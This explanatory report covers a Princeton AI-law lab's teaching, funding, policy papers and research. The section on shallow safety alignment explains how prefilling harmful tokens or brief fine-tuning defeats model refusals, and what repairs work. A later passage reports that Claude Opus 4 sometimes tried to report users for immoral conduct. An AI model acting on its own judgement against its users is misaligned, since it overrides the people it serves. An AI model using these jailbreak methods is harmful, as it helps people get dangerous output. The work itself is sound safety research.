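The classes covered one area of law at a time, from copyright and privacy to national security and antitrust, and ended by comparing European Union regulation, Chinese regulation and international agreements. Students read court documents as well as scholarship. For a class on discrimination, they read a ruling in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software. Henderson asked whether the software company should be liable or only the employer that used its product. He then asked whether a company such as OpenAI should be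 liable if its model powered the software.

Henderson also assigned readings that contradict each other. In the class on free speech, one article treated AI output as constitutionally protected speech, and another was titled *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. Students had to choose a position and explain how they would judge whether it was correct. In a later class, Henderson returned to the problem he had seen in the Dutch benefits scandal. He asked whether it matters that a human reviews an algorithm's decisions and, if so, how to make sure the reviewer does the job.

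Henderson had co-written some of the readings. The class on liability required part of the 2023 article *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, and the fair use paper was optional.

### Funding and ties to industry

Some individual awards are known, but not the lab's budget or main funders. Princeton University's engineering school reported that Henderson received a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, "to accelerate humanities research". According to CITP's *Xiangyu Qi*, a Princeton fellowship and an OpenAI Superalignment Grant supported Qi's doctoral research. State technology staff and engineers at AWS, where Henderson once worked, gave the lab practical help with the public defender project.

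Some of this support comes from companies whose technology the group uses or studies. OpenAI helped fund Qi's research and later hired him, and Lucy He's posts at Google and Anthropic are similar ties. Such ties can give academics access to models and computing power that a university lacks, but they also give researchers a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products they may have to criticise.

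### Policy papers with Stanford researchers

Henderson has kept some formal ties to Stanford. RegLab lists him as a faculty affiliate, and his Stanford profile calls him a visiting professor at the law school. But the profile's biography still describes him as a student, so it is unreliable on his current status. Stanford Law School's *AI Faculty* list omits him, though it may not cover visitors. It is uncertain whether he still holds the visiting title.

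In 2024 Henderson co-authored two policy papers with Narayanan at Princeton and Percy Liang at Stanford, who had been on his thesis committee. In one, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Henderson and their co-authors argued that AI companies' terms of service discourage outsiders from red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Someone who tests whether a model will give dangerous advice may break the rules against misuse, and could then lose an account or face legal action. Some companies run access programs for researchers, but *A Safe Harbor* describes these as too limited and too dependent on the companies.

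It proposed that companies promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research and to protect the researchers from losing their accounts. This safe harbour would protect the people who test developers' products, whereas the one in Henderson's 2023 fair use paper was meant for the developers themselves.

A voluntary promise commits a company only to what its wording covers, and the company can withdraw it. If the promise is broad, people who want harmful output may pose as researchers. An independent body could check who qualifies, but that takes time and money. Researchers with the fewest connections might also find it hardest to get approval.

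The other joint paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, was about models whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors argued that such models spread power more widely and make research easier, but that developers can't monitor their use or take them back. They proposed judging the danger by marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with existing technology. A model adds little risk if it only repeats instructions from a public website, but it could add a great deal if it helps a beginner through steps no website explains.

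An analyst using the paper's framework first identifies a threat, then considers how serious it already is and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily society could defend against this marginal risk, and states any assumptions. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, existing research was not good enough to measure the marginal risk, according to the paper.

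That conclusion leaves the policy question open. Supporters of open models can say that nobody has shown a large added risk, while critics can answer that a developer who waits for proof may get it only after an irreversible release. Qi and colleagues later found weaknesses in built-in safeguards, which supports the critics' case. The models of 2026 are also far more capable than those the paper examined, so its assessment of the evidence needs updating even if its method is still useful.

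Henderson wrote a third policy paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence for Legal Applications* (2024), with Kapoor and Narayanan. They disputed the claim that AI was about to transform the legal profession. Their argument was based on how easily people can check AI's results. A lawyer can usually tell whether an AI system has sorted documents by topic correctly. A legal argument is harder to evaluate because good lawyers may disagree about it, and a prediction about an undecided case is harder still. The tasks that would change the profession most are also among the hardest to test, so people are especially likely to rely on AI too much for them.

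Scores on professional exams don't solve this problem, because a model may have seen similar questions in training and exam questions differ from lawyers' daily work. AI has improved enormously since 2024, so any judgement from that year about what it can do is out of date. But evaluation is still difficult, because lawyers still disagree about the answers to disputed legal questions, however capable the model is. The public defender project avoids much of that difficulty by using AI to find documents and leaving the legal judgement to the lawyers who read them.

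## What the lab's main projects found, 2024 to 2026

### Safety training that stops after a few words

When a safety-trained chatbot refuses a harmful request, it usually refuses in its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that much of a model's safety depends on those words. They called the problem shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's output. The team, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, presented the work in April 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It won an Outstanding Paper Award, according to Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*.

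A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and the text so far. The team compared models before and after safety training (the "base" and "aligned" versions). It paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured, at each position in an answer, how far the two versions' predictions differed. The measure was the KL divergence,

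D = Σ P_aligned(v) log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. D is zero when the predictions are identical. For both Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

The team also forced base models to begin their answers with a refusal. The Llama 2 base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from ordinary text that people who start to refuse usually carry on refusing. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers just by making the opening words of a refusal more likely.

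This shortcut is weak because the probability of a harmful answer is P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token). Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, even if the second is still close to 1. An attacker who gets past the first token is then likely to get the rest of the harmful answer. When the team supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning can also remove the protection quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

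The first repair trains the model on answers that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Normal training lacks such examples because people don't naturally write them, so the team made some from 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model trained on the plain refusal. The other half, it trained on text that began with up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then switched abruptly to the refusal. The team mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

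The attack's success rate with five harmful tokens supplied fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. The success rate of an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the request fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Most scores on tests of general ability barely changed. The repaired model was still vulnerable to deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

The second repair is for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Ordinary fine-tuning makes each token in the customer's data more likely. The new method multiplies the update at position t by a weight,

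wₜ = 2σ(βₜ[log P_aligned − log P_new]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the two probabilities are those that the original and fine-tuned models give the token. At first they are equal and the weight is 1. As the fine-tuned model's probability rises above the original's, the weight falls towards zero, and it falls faster when βₜ is large. The team set β high for the first five tokens and low after that, so the opening of an answer could change only a little while the rest adapted almost normally.

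After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this method, compared with 88.9% without it. The method usually had little effect on performance on harmless tasks, although Llama 2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% after fine-tuning on school mathematics. It only works if the company controls the fine-tuning. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can use the ordinary method instead, so it doesn't solve the problem that Henderson's earlier work on task blocking addressed.

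Prateek Mittal, who led the project with Henderson, told Princeton Engineering that deeper alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient. Later work supports his caution. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the concentration of safety training in a response's first few words to the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have started. After the first few words of a refusal, the base model already assigns a high probability to the rest. The training error for a token is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigns to it, so the later tokens produce little error and most of the learning happens at the start.

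Their proof assumes that the later probabilities are close to 1. They consider measured values of around 0.5 high for ordinary language, so the theory fits real models only loosely. But Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can start by refusing and then produce harmful content well into its answer. They conclude that a model should learn to recover at any point.

How widely shallow alignment applies in 2026 is less certain. Qi and colleagues' main experiments used small models that are now several generations old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the problem as a known property of current models, but cites the original paper as its evidence. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) considers the broader hypothesis that training can change refusals more easily than underlying knowledge, and finds support for it only in selected models and settings. The problem also seems treatable. The training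 method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as its baseline between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Rules with more than one reasonable reading

Some developers use written principles to train their models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model picks which of two answers better follows a principle, and its choices guide the training. The result therefore depends on how that model interprets the principle.

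In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) call it interpretive ambiguity when a rule's wording supports more than one reading. For example, one of Anthropic's principles favoured the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Suppose a user asks for help faking clinical trial results. On a narrow reading, the model should refuse. On a broad reading, it should also alert the drug regulator, because a dangerous medicine could harm many people. The researchers note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users for seriously immoral conduct, but acknowledge that it is hard to show such a principle was the cause.

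Courts face the same difficulty but have ways to limit it. Judges follow precedent, higher courts review their decisions, and rules of thumb called canons guide how judges read statutes. Government agencies also turn vague laws into detailed regulations. Henderson and his colleagues argue that AI training has no comparable safeguards, and they tested substitutes for the canons and the regulations.

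The team first measured the disagreement by having five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judge whether chatbot answers complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's earlier constitution. The answers came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The team then used 5,000 conversations to test its remedies on the most disputed rules.

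It scored disagreement with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ P(y) log P(y), where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. The score is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A four-to-one split scores about 0.72.

The first remedy was to tell the judges how to read a rule. The team wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that considers the rule's purpose. On the five rules tested, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. No single strategy worked for every rule. Many helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

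The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model played all 12 interpreters, each following a different strategy, while a smaller model proposed new wording. In one version of the method, the smaller model also earned a reward for staying close to the original text. The best rewrites almost eliminated disagreement:

| Subject of the rule | Change in wording | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
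|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" became "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | "respect" became "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought, expression and religion | "respect" became a ban on content that violates the right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Overall threats to humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
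| Long-term risks for humanity | "minimize" became "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These scores don't measure whether the agreed reading is correct. Judges told to approve every answer would also agree perfectly. The original torture rule requires the model to "discourage and oppose" slavery, while the revision only forbids promoting it. A neutral history of slavery might break the original rule but would satisfy the revision. The interpreters agree more because the revision requires less. He and colleagues use this pair to show that meaning can shift, although their discussion swaps the original and the revision. Most of their seven human reviewers found no substantial change in the selected rewrites, which is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a rule still reflects its author's intent.

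Legal scholarship gives further reasons for caution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that canons of interpretation cannot remove all uncertainty because they need interpretation themselves. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model's confident answer about what a legal term means can hide a choice between competing values. If reasonable people dispute a rule, judges who all reach the same verdict may simply share a bias.

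The same question came up in the lab's follow-up, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The models judged 500 scenarios against the whole list, and then against each rule separately. In one scenario, a chatbot recommended that a parent try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full list.

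The two methods gave conflicting verdicts in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Part of that increase is probably arithmetic, because a violation verdict on any one rule counts as a violation of the whole list. If separate judgements wrongly flagged each rule only 2% of the time, 57 of them would produce at least one false alarm in about 68% of scenarios. This can't explain the whole increase, since most rules also showed a significant shift when tested individually, nearly always towards leniency.

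Liao and colleagues then trained one model to make its verdicts on the full list match its separate ones, which reduced the conflict rate from 71% to 38%. They note that training in the other direction would be equally valid. Someone has to decide whether the stricter or the more lenient verdict is right, because consistency alone can't show that.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has given its models more room for judgement. The company wrote in a post about Claude's 2026 constitution that models need to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", as quoted in Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude*. The constitution still firmly prohibits a few things, such as helping to create weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's Model Spec also has firm rules, called "root" instructions, which Liao and colleagues explain that lower-ranking rules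 may not override.

Rewriting rules is less useful as a general remedy for Anthropic, because the company deliberately chose broad standards. As He and colleagues accept, such standards can be reasonable when circumstances are hard to predict, but only if some institution guards against misreadings. Leaving more to a model's judgement therefore strengthens their case for measuring how differently models interpret the same principle. Rewriting is still useful for firm prohibitions, where a developer wants as little room for interpretation as possible.

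### A search tool for public defenders

The partnership that New Jersey's governor announced in April 2024 produced the OPD Resource Library, which the state's Office of the Public Defender launched on 8 July 2026. It searches about 3,000 of the office's legal briefs, along with internal documents and public directives. Defenders already reused arguments from colleagues' old briefs, but the material was spread across offices and servers, according to the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026).

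The office first tried more ambitious uses of AI. Experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a tool that writes answers based on documents the user supplies, and 66% of the answers had problems. Some contained invented citations, while others missed the legal context or rambled. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also considered searching all case law, but worried that lawyers might rely on decisions that higher courts had since overturned. They settled on searching briefs, which defenders already used and trusted.

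The library divides its documents into about 140,000 paragraphs. A model converts each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so paragraphs with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a lawyer enters a question, the system converts it the same way and looks for the closest paragraphs. It returns the original document with the relevant passage highlighted. AI-written summaries help lawyers decide which documents to open, but the summaries stay hidden until a lawyer asks for them, carry a warning and can't be copied. Everything runs on the state's own secure systems.

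In three rounds of testing, defenders entered 194 searches and judged 66% of the paragraphs they rated as relevant. The system did worst on keyword-style searches, 38% of which gave unhelpful results. One defender searched for "reverse 404b", which concerns evidence that someone other than the client has committed similar acts. The embedding models returned only material on the ordinary 404(b) rule, which prosecutors typically use against defendants.

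The briefs are confidential, so the team built a public benchmark from 170 of the defenders' searches and 856 public documents. The team tested eight ordinary retrieval models on it and measured recall at five, the average share of a search's known relevant paragraphs that appear in the top five results. The best model scored 37.08% and the weakest 19.30%. These scores understate how useful the results are, because a search with three relevant paragraphs scores only 33% if one of them appears, and one may be enough for the lawyer. Relevance is also partly a matter of opinion, and an independent annotator's agreement with the team was only fair.

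Training models on existing legal benchmarks, such as one built from bar exam questions, made them worse at finding what defenders needed. Training on artificial searches that resembled real ones did help, as did expanding each search with a short legal analysis. Together these raised one small model's score from 27.40% to 36.26%, almost level with the best model, which was much larger. Stammbach and colleagues caution that the results come from a single office and may not apply elsewhere.

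The lab also asked defenders around the country what they wanted from AI. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people, all but one of them current or former public defenders. Sixteen were eager for help with evidence, such as transcribing recordings ("I read a lot faster than I can hear," one said) or finding the moment in hours of police video when an officer reads a suspect his rights.

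The interviewees worried most about confidentiality. Some prosecutors share sensitive evidence only on condition that defenders don't put it into AI systems. Interviewees also worried about cost and about plausible summaries that misstate a case, and those who taught feared that students wouldn't develop their own judgement. Interviewees saw little role for AI in courtroom advocacy or defence strategy, and they didn't want it to replace conversations with clients. The sample is small, and people who volunteer for an interview about AI may be unusually interested in it.

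Cheong and colleagues had expected legal research to be the main opportunity, but many interviewees said it was a fairly small part of their work. The library therefore gives defenders the privacy and checkable sources they asked for, but doesn't address the task they most wanted help with. It is still a reasonable place to start, because a bad search result is easier to notice than an omission from a summary of 12 hours of video.

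Stammbach and Henderson report that Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the New Jersey office, has said gathering the core arguments for a brief now takes seconds instead of hours. She is well placed to know, but she is also promoting her own office's project. The published tests measured relevance, not time saved or results for clients.

### Nuclear secrets and state AI laws

The lab also does more traditional legal analysis. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson ask whether US states can regulate the risk that an AI model will reveal how to build a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 may already cover that risk. Under the Act's "born secret" doctrine, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never seen a classified document.

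The main precedent is from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily blocked it. Zhang and Henderson reason that a model could combine ideas from its training data in the same way. A company that runs its own model can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. But the weights themselves might be secret if anyone can download them and extract the information.

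Federal law can displace state law, a principle called preemption. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable for certain mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act has no clause that preserves state law on nuclear information, so a court might hold that only the federal government can regulate it. The argument doesn't apply to the chemical and biological risks that SB 1047 also covered.

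It also rests on an uncertain precedent, because the 1979 ruling came from a single trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. The Act's penalties require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the information will be used that way. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own public warnings about nuclear risks could help prove it had reason to believe this. If so, the law would give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers they ought to disclose.

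Zhang and Henderson recommend that the federal government set clear thresholds and give developers, including small ones, a standard way to have their models tested. In July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would create a program at the Department of Energy (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) to test models before their public release (Deseret News, 2026). The bill resembles part of what Zhang and Henderson proposed, although there is no sign that their analysis inspired it. Zhang and Henderson also raise a doubt that testing wouldn't settle: if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets from public sources, controlling the later steps towards a weapon may be more effective than controlling the information itself.
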